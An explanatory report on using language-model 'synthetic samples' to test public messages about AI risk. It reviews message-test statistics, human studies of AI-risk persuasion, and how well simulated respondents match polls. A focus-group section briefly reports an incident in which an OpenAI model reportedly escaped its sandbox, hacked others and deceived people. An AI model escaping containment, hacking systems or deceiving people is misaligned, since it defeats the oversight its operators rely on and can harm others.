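# Can language models stand in for human audiences when testing AI risk messages?

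## What is a simulated audience, and what would it be used for?

A simulated audience is a group of imaginary survey respondents whose answers come from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A researcher describes a person to the model, asks how that person would answer a survey question, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions that together match a population, such as adults in the United States. Each described person, together with the model's answers, is a simulated respondent. Researchers also call the whole set a "synthetic sample" or a "silicon sample", a name that Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced in *Out of One, Many* (2022). Pollsters, market researchers and political campaigns are interested in simulated respondents because they cost almost nothing. People who want to warn the public about artificial intelligence have the same reason to be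 interested, since testing warnings on real people is slow and expensive.

### The message test

Suppose a charity has written twenty draft messages about AI risk and can afford to publicise only one. Some drafts quote scientists who fear human extinction, while others describe lost jobs or fraudsters who clone a relative's voice. The staff and the board will probably prefer different drafts.

To find out, the charity can run a message test, which is a randomised experiment. It recruits people and randomly assigns each of them to a group. Each group reads one of the messages, except for a control group, which reads nothing or a text on an unrelated subject. Everyone then answers the same outcome question, such as how worried they are about harm from AI on a scale from 0 to 100. Because assignment is random, the groups are similar on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else,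 so a difference between their average answers must come from the message or from chance. The treatment effect is the part that comes from the message. If the control group averages 55 and the readers of message 7 average 58, the estimated effect of message 7 is 3 points.

Luck is what makes the test expensive. People differ widely in how worried they are about AI, whatever they have just read, so two small groups will often differ by several points for no reason at all. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 25 points. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

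n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (effect)²

The 1.96 reflects the convention that a test should detect an effect only 5% of the time when a message has none. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real effect of the stated size four times out of five. The formula gives about 1,090 people per group for a 3-point effect and about 9,800 for a 1-point difference between two messages, because detecting an effect one-third the size requires nine times as many people.

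Testing twenty messages against a control group takes 21 groups, so the charity needs about 22,900 people to detect 3-point effects and about 196,000 to distinguish messages one point apart. Tewari reports in *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* that one survey provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people. Even at $10,000 per thousand, the smaller test would cost about $229,000. A message test can be shorter than ten minutes, and asking the outcome question both before and after the message can cut the sample by half or more, but the test would still be expensive for a charity. The top score could also mislead, because with 1,090 people per group, chance alone would make the highest-scoring of twenty equally good messages look about 1.4 points better than the average.

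Effects of one to three percentage points are realistic, at least in politics. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments on 617 advertisements from 51 US campaigns, with over 500,000 respondents. Measured right after viewing, the average effect on vote choice was 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 races and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Differences between advertisements were smaller, with a standard deviation of roughly half the average effect. Popular theories of what persuades, such as negative tone, appeals to anger or new facts about a candidate, explained very little of the variation, and features that seemed to work in 2018 did not work in 2020. This is a good reason to test messages rather than rely on expert judgement. Messages may well change people's worry about AI more easily than advertisements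 change their votes.

### How to build the audience

A simulated audience replaces recruited participants. Its maker starts with a description of the population, because a language model without one would reflect whoever writes most on the internet. Argyle and colleagues took their descriptions from participants in large US surveys and created one simulated respondent for each person. Verasight, a survey company, built a more recent simulated audience for *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* The company drew 1,000 personas per state from a table with 21 million cells, each representing a combination of characteristics, and calibrated the table to the 2024 election result and national figures for party identification.

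Next comes the persona prompt, the text that describes the person. For the charity's test it might read:

> You are a 47-year-old man living in Ohio. You are white, you work as an electrician and you did not go to college. You usually vote Republican and you follow the news a little. You have just read this message: [message 7]. How worried are you that AI will cause serious harm to society, from 0 (not at all) to 100 (extremely)? Reply with a number only.

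For the control group, the researcher deletes the sentence with the message. Most studies use prompts about this simple. According to *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), a typical prompt contains demographics, the question, the answer choices and a request for neatly formatted output. Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3, a 2020 model that continued text, so they wrote a first-person backstory ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and stopped where the answer should begin.

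The wording of a prompt can determine whether a model gives usable answers. When Bisbee and colleagues tried the method in 2023, their early prompts often produced refusals or free-form text. Their *Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* reports that refusals became rarer when the prompt told the model to answer from the person's perspective and "use only knowledge about politics that they would have". The researchers then had to specify the output format row by row, like a spreadsheet.

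The researcher can read the answer in two ways. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then draws one. The researcher can record the result, say "62", though a second run may give "70". The researcher can also skip the draw and use the probabilities themselves, as Argyle and colleagues did for votes. They ended the backstory with "In 2016, I voted for" and added up the probabilities of all the tokens that meant Trump, including different spellings of "Donald". The choice can change the results. If each of 100 personas gives "worried" a probability of 60%, random draws produce about 60 worried respondents, while keeping only the most likely answer produces 100.

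The researcher then sends each persona to the model 21 times, once with each of the 20 messages and once with none. The model doesn't remember earlier requests, so one message can't affect the response to the next, as it could with a person. A thousand personas make 21,000 requests. For a sense of the cost, one of Argyle and colleagues' three studies cost $29.

A persona prompt contains perhaps ten facts about a type of person. A digital twin simulates one real individual, and its prompt contains far more. According to the web page *synthetic respondents*, group-level simulation is meant to reproduce how opinion divides among, for example, Republicans aged 30 to 45, whereas a twin is meant to predict what a specific person would say. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) provides a public dataset for building twins, with over 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. The prompt can contain the person's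 past answers word for word or a profile based on them, followed by the new questions. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026), the model answers all the new questions at once, and the researchers repeat the request up to ten times if a computer cannot read the reply. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) tested twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, on 183 held-back questions. With the full history available, the raw record of past answers predicted answers more accurately than a written summary for all three models.

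Fine-tuning, unlike persona prompts and twins, changes the model itself. Researchers continue training the model on survey results until it reproduces how a group's answers to a question were distributed. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) cites projects that have done this for public opinion, including one for populations around the world. This method requires past surveys, and the model presumably does best on questions similar to the ones in those surveys.

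### Four things to ask of it

The charity might want the topline, which is the result for the whole population, such as how worried the public already is about AI. It might want group differences, to see whether older people or Republicans need a different message. It might care about the spread of opinion, since an average of 50 can describe a lukewarm public or one that is half alarmed and half indifferent. It also wants to know the effects of its messages, or at least their ranking. A simulated audience can get one of these right and another wrong, as some invented averages on the 0–100 worry scale show.

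| | Real people | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 55 | 65 | 55 | 55 |
| After message 1 | 58 | 68 | 63 | 56 |
| After message 2 | 56 | 66 | 58 | 58 |

Model A would make a bad poll, because it is 10 points out, but a perfect message test, because the error is the same in every row and cancels when you subtract one row from another. Model B has the right topline and picks the right message, but makes both effects far too large. Model C also has the right topline but would lead the charity to publish the weaker message, and you couldn't tell this from the first row. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the point in its title: answers that look statistically like human answers do not establish that a model can predict what an intervention will do. The economist Steve Bickley also separates ranking from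 size, noting that a tool may pick the better of two messages and still be unreliable about whether the difference is tiny or very large.

The charity could also skip the personas and ask the model directly how much message 7 would move the average American. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026) treats simulation and prediction as separate roles that need different validation, so success at one is weak evidence for success at the other.

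All of these answers can go wrong through sampling error or through bias. Sampling error comes from chance differences in who is sampled, and quadrupling the sample only halves it. Bias is an error in one direction that stays the same however many answers come in, like a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy every morning. Simulating more respondents can remove nearly all the sampling error at almost no cost, but it doesn't reduce bias. Suppose the charity's model overstates worry by 6 points. If its simulated respondents varied as much as real people do, ten thousand of them would give an average with a margin of error of half a point, but that average would still be 6 points too high. A random sample of 17 real people would typically land about as close. Human surveys have biases too, since people who agree to answer differ from people who refuse, but a large simulated sample can look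 precise while being further off.

### Present and proposed uses

Political campaigns already use simulated audiences. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republican strategists in the US poll simulated voters built by a company called Aaru, whose platform also predicts how voters may respond to advertisements. They also use a platform called MiroFish to forecast how events might shift opinion. Democrats have been slower to take up AI. Akashic, which sells "virtual voter panels", advertises results in under five minutes, compared with three to four weeks for a focus group, but this claim doesn't address accuracy. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) lists business uses such as estimating what people would pay for a product and comparing versions of a web page before launch.

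Tests on real people remain common. Swayable's *six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026* reports that the company ran tests for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts in 2025. In *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, Deane (2026) writes that the center, a large US polling organisation, doesn't "use AI to create or model synthetic public opinion."

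Political parties are also interested in simulated focus groups, in which several personas discuss a topic with each other. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the value of these groups depends on their purpose. A party that wants to watch people work out in conversation what an issue means to them needs real people, however low the stakes, because simulated participants tend to flatter, drift out of character and suppress minority views. Simulation is more acceptable for comparing messages. A bare persona prompt may be enough for internal brainstorming, but riskier decisions require simulated voters based more firmly on real data, and the riskiest require a check with real people. The paper also warns of "results shopping", in which a faction commissions simulations until one gives the answer it wanted. Novelli added in an interview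 for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) that models imitate average behaviour well and outliers badly, and in politics the outliers are often the people who change other people's minds.

Proposals for using simulated audiences differ in how much they rely on the model. Replacement relies on it most, because simulated respondents answer instead of people and errors of every kind directly affect the decision. In *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, a column in a campaign trade magazine, Porter (2026) objects that a synthetic respondent is a prediction and "not a faster or less expensive voter". Argyle and colleagues proposed something closer to a pilot study, in which researchers try out question wordings and choose measures on the model before collecting human data. Bickley likewise expects forecasts to supplement the small pilots that researchers run before an expensive experiment.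 Screening uses the model only to drop the weaker drafts. If it cut the charity's twenty messages to five, the human test would need about 6,500 people instead of 22,900, though a model that ranked no better than chance would discard the best message three times out of four.

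## How do real people respond to messages about AI risk?

Many Americans say they are concerned about AI when asked, but few rank it among their top worries. In early 2025 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked about 5,600 US adults how much they worried about AI's effects on their lives and on society; 37% answered "only a little bit" and 19% "not at all". In October 2025 Travis M. asked 403 people a similar question for the group Clearer Thinking (*Study Report*), but used the word "concern" and asked about society and their own lives separately. 55% chose one of the two highest levels of concern for society, and 35% did so for themselves. In a poll by the magazine The Argument, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two top issues. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues, although it had gained more importance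 over the year than any other issue.

Clearer Thinking's participants also rated 16 concerns. Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and job losses. Superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything, ranked 13th, though its average rating was still above "somewhat concerned". People who worried about one item tended to worry about the others. Rethink Priorities also found that people who agreed that AI poses severe dangers were more likely to agree with statements about bias and privacy.

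Support for AI regulation is already so high that a message can hardly raise it. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% of adults favoured making companies publish their safety tests. A charity that used this as its outcome question could measure a gain of at most 11 percentage points, so it would do better to ask how strongly people support the rule.

### A ranking of eighteen messages

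The Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to make the public care about AI risk, ran the best-known comparison of themes. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 18 short messages to 1,063 people in the United States on 20 and 21 October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final).

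The researchers wanted to know which messages would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person answered 15 questions, which each showed four randomly chosen messages and asked for the most and least compelling. In this method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, picking a message as most compelling raises its score, and picking it as least compelling lowers it. A score of zero means people made both choices equally often. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance had little influence on the scores.

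Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children also did well, and the three messages on that theme had the most similar scores. Weapons scored in the middle. Inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk having the lowest average. The paper's abstract puts existential risk last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

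MaxDiff ranks messages against each other but doesn't measure whether any of them has an effect. Somebody who would ignore all 18 messages still has to pick a best one, and there was no control group. The existential messages could therefore have come last and still made people more worried, or the jobs messages could have come first and changed nothing. With only three messages per theme, the wording of one message can also greatly lower a theme's average. One message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality did this to the mental health theme, whose average score was zero without it.

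Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates, and most of their paper argues for campaigning on present harms. They give three psychological reasons why existential messages fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with things they can't relate to their own lives. Their data fit these reasons poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also reminders of death, yet they outscored existential risk, inequality and mental health, and focus groups discussing children kept returning to two teenagers who had died by suicide. Personal relevance fits the data a bit better, but people over 65, many of whom are retired, were among the most responsive to jobs messages. The test didn't measure how people understand exponential growth. The researchers concede that they inferred these mechanisms from other fields and have no direct evidence that they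 apply to AI.

Some experimental evidence supports the jobs theme. Blue Rose Research, which works with Democrats, combined tests of over 1,000 political videos and found that populist messages about AI and jobs raised support for Democrats more than other topics did. However, this result is about party support, and a party can win votes by appealing to an existing fear without making people more afraid.

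### What changes after people read a message

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effects of reading about AI in three preregistered experiments, publishing their hypotheses before collecting data. The 10,800 participants in the US and the UK took part between February and June 2024. Some read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing.

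The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment, and by 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, but this increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. As a share of each scale's range, the effect was about half as large on the longer scale.

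Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test a common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. In the second experiment, the headlines did lower the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 on the ten-point scale, but this fell just short of significance after correction. The third, larger experiment found a slight rise that could be chance. Readers seem able to worry about both. But the complaint is partly about what newspapers cover and governments fund, and a survey of readers can't test that part.

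Smaller and less formal studies also tend to find small shifts. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, AI Impacts asked people how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment, showed them one of eleven arguments, and asked again. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it, for an average rise of about 1.3%. AI Impacts calls the work "scrappy" and doesn't say in its write-up whether it assigned the arguments at random.

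Some of the AI Impacts results are more useful as warnings about measurement. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates far more often than people who typed a number or pressed a button, perhaps because it's hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. People who pressed buttons gave lower estimates from the start, probably because two of the buttons offered figures below 5%. In a first round of 40 people, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. AI Impacts also included a dummy argument, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments.

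In a separate part of the Clearer Thinking study, about half the participants read a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the rest also read a longer description with examples. The longer texts raised average concern by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which Travis M. treats as no difference because it wasn't statistically significant. But detecting a difference that small (3.5% of the scale) would take about 800 people per group if answers vary as much as in the charity's example, and this study had about 200. The study was therefore too small to distinguish a useless description from one that works about as well as a typical political advertisement.

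Longer exposure may have a larger effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of article excerpts about catastrophic risks. Afterwards the readers viewed AI's impact on society more negatively, and the data favoured a change over no change by more than 100,000 to one. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but the researchers asked different questions on that topic before and after, which could explain some of the drop. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the readers changed their views about humans losing control of AI. The other 718 participants read neutral articles, and it made little or no difference whether these described AI in human terms ("how they think") or mechanical ones.

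Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after an hour-long event at Harvard. The speaker was Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 51% to 57%. It rose by 12 points among those who had heard a little about the subject and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Among ten self-described experts it fell by 4, because two of them lowered their estimates. The respondents had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, their initial average was twice the one AI Impacts found, and they knew which answer the speaker hoped for.

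| | Comparison | Change | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, first experiment | Existential headlines or none | +0.28 (1 to 5) | 7% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment | Existential headlines or none | +0.25 (1 to 5) | 6% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, third experiment | Existential headlines or none | +0.31 (1 to 10), not significant | 3% |
| Travis M. | Long or short descriptions | +0.14 (0 to 4), not significant | 3.5% |
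| AI Impacts | Before and after one argument | +1.3% | 1% |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after an event | +6 points (0 to 100) | 6% |

The numbers are much larger when people describe their own change of mind. In a pilot study by Wilson, 52% said a three-minute article on superintelligence had left them moderately or much more concerned. That figure could be right, but asking people whether an article made them more concerned encourages them to say yes, and there is no control group for comparison.

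### Executives' warnings and the Hugging Face incident

None of these experiments varied who gives the warning. The nearest evidence comes from focus groups run by the research firm Engagious and reported in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, participants continuously register their reactions while listening to a script, then discuss it. Engagious ran a first round in late July 2026 and a second in August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

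The first script argued that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. Both groups supported the six proposed regulations, including incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

Before the second round, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Engagious' summary, an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (a closed environment for testing), hacked others and engaged in deception. In the second round, Engagious used this story in place of the executives. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. The later warnings of catastrophe no longer struck them as scaremongering. Conservatives now grudgingly accepted regulation,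 but still preferred specific rules to "more regulation".

The story may well have caused this, but Engagious changed other things too. The new script admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it dehumanises them, which scored much better. Engagious doesn't report how many people took part. If each round had 20 conservatives, and their ratings varied as widely as the worry scores in the charity's example, chance could easily produce a 15-point gap between rounds. Participants in a group also hear one another, so one person's horror can spread to others.

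Focus groups are better at revealing concerns that researchers didn't think to ask about. One liberal woman wanted to know who would regulate the regulators. Some conservative men feared that China would ignore any limits the US placed on itself, and most of these men favoured a binding international agreement. Participants compared the incident to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. A charity could draft a new message based on each of these reactions, but it would then need an experiment to find out whether the message works.

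Other evidence fits the finding about executives. The argument from expert opinion did worst in the AI Impacts poll. A reader of the poll's write-up suggested that people whose own estimates of extinction risk were higher than the 5% cited in the argument may have moved down towards that figure. Blue Rose Research's polling found distrust of reassurance too, with only 26% trusting leaders in government and technology who say that AI won't cause widespread job losses.

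### Does it help to mention extinction?

Warnings about existential harm seemed to work in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments but not in the Seismic test, which measured something different. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether headlines changed a belief about AI, while Trippenbach and colleagues' Seismic test asked which message gives the best reason to act. People can accept that AI might be catastrophic and still do nothing about it. In The Argument's poll, a quarter of voters thought that humanity could go extinct but didn't rank AI as an important issue. Hoes and Gilardi's participants also considered existential harm less likely than present harm, even just after reading about it, which is consistent with its low ranking in the Seismic test.

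Wording probably also matters, because "existential risk" covers very different scenarios. The AI Impacts arguments that raised estimates most were about human affairs getting out of control, for example through dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments about AI as a new species or a hostile agent raised them less. Only about 45 people saw each argument, so this is weak evidence, but weapons also scored well above existential risk in the Seismic test. People may find it easier to picture humans misusing AI than AI acting on its own.

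Survey answers are just as sensitive to wording. Blue Rose Research found that 18% of respondents were optimistic about AI's "long-term impact" on society, while 44% were optimistic about its "future development". AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 57% would ban a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% would choose a ban when the alternative was a data centre with safeguards. These gaps of 26 and 19 points are much larger than the effect of any message in these experiments.

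The studies' dates explain less of the disagreement. Hoes and Gilardi collected their data in 2024 and Seismic in 2025, but Rethink Priorities found only a slight increase in worry between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Summer 2026 may be different, since the Hugging Face story gave campaigners an event to point to. If Engagious is right about the story's effect, a catastrophic message that failed in 2025 could work now.

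### What a simulated audience would have to reproduce

The effects a simulation would need to reproduce are small and come from a minority of respondents. About two thirds of the people in the AI Impacts poll and 61% of those at Harvard gave the same answer twice, and some of those who changed their answer moved in the opposite direction from the average. A simulation in which every respondent becomes slightly more worried could match the average and still misrepresent how people react.

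Answers differ by party much more on some questions about AI than on others. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who ran an experiment with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy, start from the observation that AI has not become strongly polarising. Rethink Priorities found that Democrats worry more than Republicans. Clearer Thinking found no link between politics and overall concern, but a sample of 403 will often miss a weak one. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July 2026, similar shares of Democrats (41%) and Republicans (36%) expected AI to affect the country badly, but 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had regulated it too little. A language model that simulates Republicans as simply less afraid of AI would get most of these results wrong, and it wouldn't reproduce the distrust of executives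 either.

To stand in for real audiences, a language model also has to simulate people who know little about AI, even though it was trained on far more text about AI than almost anyone has read. In the Annenberg survey, 24% of adults had heard little or nothing about AI, and the Harvard results suggest that people new to the topic change their views most.

Opinion can also change within months on some questions but not others. Between February–March and June–July 2026, opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% among US adults, and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. To match both results, a model whose training data ended in the spring would have had to predict the rise in opposition to data centres and little or no change in expectations of harm.

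## How closely do simulated respondents match real survey results?

Researchers check the overall results of simulated surveys by using questions that real people have also answered. One recent simulation came within about two percentage points of the human result on questions that pollsters ask constantly, but missed by as much as 13 points on newer questions.

### The first tests

Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 predict how participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, voted in elections between 2012 and 2020. According to Verasight, the predictions matched people's votes 90% of the time.

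That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the descriptions included each person's party. About nine in ten Americans who identify with a party vote for its presidential candidate, so you could get close to 90% by assuming they all do. A 90% match also doesn't guarantee an accurate topline. A candidate's predicted share will be exactly right if the mistakes cancel out, but 10 points too high if they all favour that candidate.

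Bisbee and colleagues described 7,530 ANES participants to ChatGPT and had it rate 16 groups, such as immigrants, Muslims and the Republican Party, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They ran this 30 times per person, producing 3.6 million ratings. The simulated averages put the groups in roughly the right order, and each was within one standard deviation of the human average. But this is a loose standard. In the charity's example, where worry has a standard deviation of 25 points, a simulated average could be off by 24 points and still meet it.

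The simulated ratings also varied too little, and they were often related to people's traits in the wrong way. Bisbee and colleagues estimated how each rating depended on age, income, ideology and other traits in both the human and simulated data. The two estimates differed significantly in 48% of cases, and in about a third of those they pointed in opposite directions, so a researcher using only the simulation would have drawn the opposite conclusion about 15% of the time.

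These errors matter even for planning a human study, the modest use that Argyle and colleagues proposed. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many people they would need to detect the growth in hostility between Democrats and Republicans since 2012. ChatGPT exaggerated the growth and understated how much people vary, so they got a sample size of only 33 when they used its ratings. They got nearly ten times as many with human ratings, so a study of 33 people would probably have missed the real change.

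The results also depended on the wording of the prompt and on when it was run. The same prompt gave different ratings in April and July 2023 because OpenAI had updated the model in between. A charity that tracked simulated worry from month to month could mistake a model update for a change in public worry. It could avoid this by downloading a model and running it on its own computers, where nobody else could change it.

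Bisbee and colleagues considered this an easy test for ChatGPT because American politics is well covered on the internet, the ANES is one of the best-known surveys in the world, and both elections took place before the training cut-off. ChatGPT did significantly worse on other questions and datasets.

### What a simulation has to beat

Whether a five-point error is good depends on how close the charity could get without a simulation. The simplest alternative is to reuse the last poll's result. For the share of US adults who expected AI to harm the country, the early-2026 figure was only 3 points out by mid-year, so a simulation with a five-point error would have been worse. For opposition to local data centres, the old figure was 12 points out, so the same simulation would have been much closer.

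If no poll exists, the charity can guess. Guessing 50% on every yes-or-no question works badly for popular proposals. For example, 89% of Americans favour companies publishing their safety tests, so the guess would miss by 39 points. A staff member who knows that AI rules usually poll well might guess 80% and miss by only 9 points. Few studies compare simulations with an informed guess like this, although it's what most organisations would otherwise use.

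Human surveys don't match each other perfectly, which also limits how well any simulation can score. Two random samples of 1,000 people will typically differ by about two points on a yes-or-no question that divides the public evenly. The consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs took this limit into account when they simulated 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated their willingness to buy personal-care products. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* that the simulation reached about 90% of the reliability of human surveys, meaning it agreed with the human results almost as well as repeated human surveys agree with each other. Popular AI cautions that the questions were hypothetical and that nobody checked the answers against purchases. The charity has a similar problem if it asks people whether they would sign a petition.

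Simple statistical methods are another alternative when real answers to the same question already exist. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four language models with such methods on 10 questions from the General Social Survey, which covers American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey, which covers 63 countries. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B, small enough to run on a good home computer, to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model received a person's demographics (for Americans, also their party and political views) and predicted that person's answers.

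The simplest method compared with the language models was a lookup table. To predict the answer of a 50-year-old woman with a college degree, for example, it finds real people like her in the survey data and returns their most common answer. Chen and colleagues also fitted standard prediction methods, such as logistic regression, to the same kind of data. On the American questions, the language models at best tied with the lookup table and did worse than the fitted methods. On the World Values Survey, every language model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the strongest simple method. Neither giving partial credit for near misses nor using a larger model closed the gap.

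Even so, the models reproduced the overall distribution of answers reasonably well, which is possible because mistakes about individuals can cancel out. Matching the overall distribution is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict how individuals will answer.

The lookup table only works for questions that somebody has already asked real people. A charity with a new question can't use it and might reasonably turn to a language model, but language models do worst on new questions.

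### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Verasight has tested simulated respondents repeatedly since 2025. Its *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes the company's first study, in which the models were off by about 4 points on Donald Trump's approval rating but predicted attitudes badly on less common questions. Even the 4-point error was a good result for a language model. FlowingData's *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes Verasight's finding that errors on Trump's approval and on the generic ballot (which party people want to vote for in congressional elections) ranged from 4 to 23 points, depending on the model.

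More elaborate simulations have reduced the error on familiar questions. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a later report for Verasight by Morris, Leff and Enns, describes a system called THESEUS that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval and within 1.8 on the generic ballot. On newer or lower-profile questions, it missed by up to 12.8 points. Increasing the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 cut the error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, so nearly all of it was bias. Newer models, combinations of models and live news didn't help either, and some made the answers worse.

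Published polls may explain why familiar questions are easier. News articles report the president's approval rating almost every week, often split by party, and language models are trained on many of these articles. Suppose the articles put approval at 85% among Republicans, 30% among independents and 5% among Democrats. If the simulated population is 45% Republican, 10% independent and 45% Democratic, and the personas approve at the published rate for their party, the topline will be 43.5%. That will be right if the polls were right, but the model will have done little more than copy them, which it can't do for a question that no pollster has asked.

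Another explanation is that familiar questions tend to be about party politics. Verasight describes the questions on which simulated respondents matched real ones well as both highly polarised and frequently asked. If a persona prompt names a party, the model can largely predict the answer to a polarised question from that alone, even if its training data included no polls on the question. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test polarised questions that nobody has polled, or frequently polled questions on which the parties agree.

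Neither explanation is encouraging for the charity, because there are far fewer polls about AI than about presidents, and opinion on AI doesn't follow party lines closely. If a model does produce an accurate topline on an AI question by recalling a poll, the charity could look up that poll for free instead.

Simulated respondents also tend to leave out unusual answers. The best model in Verasight's 2025 test almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of real people did. This gap could be larger for questions about AI, since about a quarter of US adults have heard little or nothing about it. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* found that when people could choose several options, they selected some that the model consistently failed to select. The charity might ask people to tick every AI risk that worries them, to find concerns it had overlooked.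 If 6% of people have such a concern, almost no simulated respondents may tick it.

### Pew's digital twins

Pew Research Center published its own test of digital twins on 30 September 2026, comparing their answers with high-quality polls. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, concludes that the twins estimated the public mood poorly. They were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. This suggests that richer descriptions of people don't solve the problem, at least not in the form Pew tried.

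Smith's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Answers can look nearly universal when a simulation keeps only each persona's most likely answer. This would harm a message test more than an ordinary error in the overall percentage would. If simulated support were already at 99%, all twenty of the charity's drafts would appear equally ineffective.

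In a guide to polling, Pew Research Center writes that many studies, including some of its own experiments, found that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate disagreement. The estimates also represented Republican views less well than Democratic ones. Pew accepts that AI may imitate people more accurately in the future.

### Elections that hadn't happened yet

Simulating an election before it happens is a good way to rule out recall. Verasight did this for 14 competitive US Senate races in November 2026. It used GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, to estimate how likely each persona was to vote for each candidate, and froze its forecasts five weeks before the election. It then compared the preliminary results with both its forecasts and the polling averages from the day of the freeze.

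| | Simulated respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error on the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error without the lean | about 6.0 points | about 5.1 points |
| Winners called | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The first row is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error across races. It gives extra weight to large errors. The third row is the scatter around the lean, and it follows from the first two because the square of the first row equals the squared lean plus the squared scatter. For the simulation, the scatter is √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0.

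An error on the margin is twice as large as the corresponding error on a candidate's share of the two-party vote. If a candidate gets 52% instead of the forecast 50%, the opponent gets 48%, and the forecast margin is off by 4 points. An 8.3-point error on the margin corresponds to about 4.2 points on each share, which is similar to the errors in some of Verasight's tests on familiar questions. GPT-6-sol evidently didn't need the results to get moderately close, so recall can't fully explain the accuracy of simulated responses.

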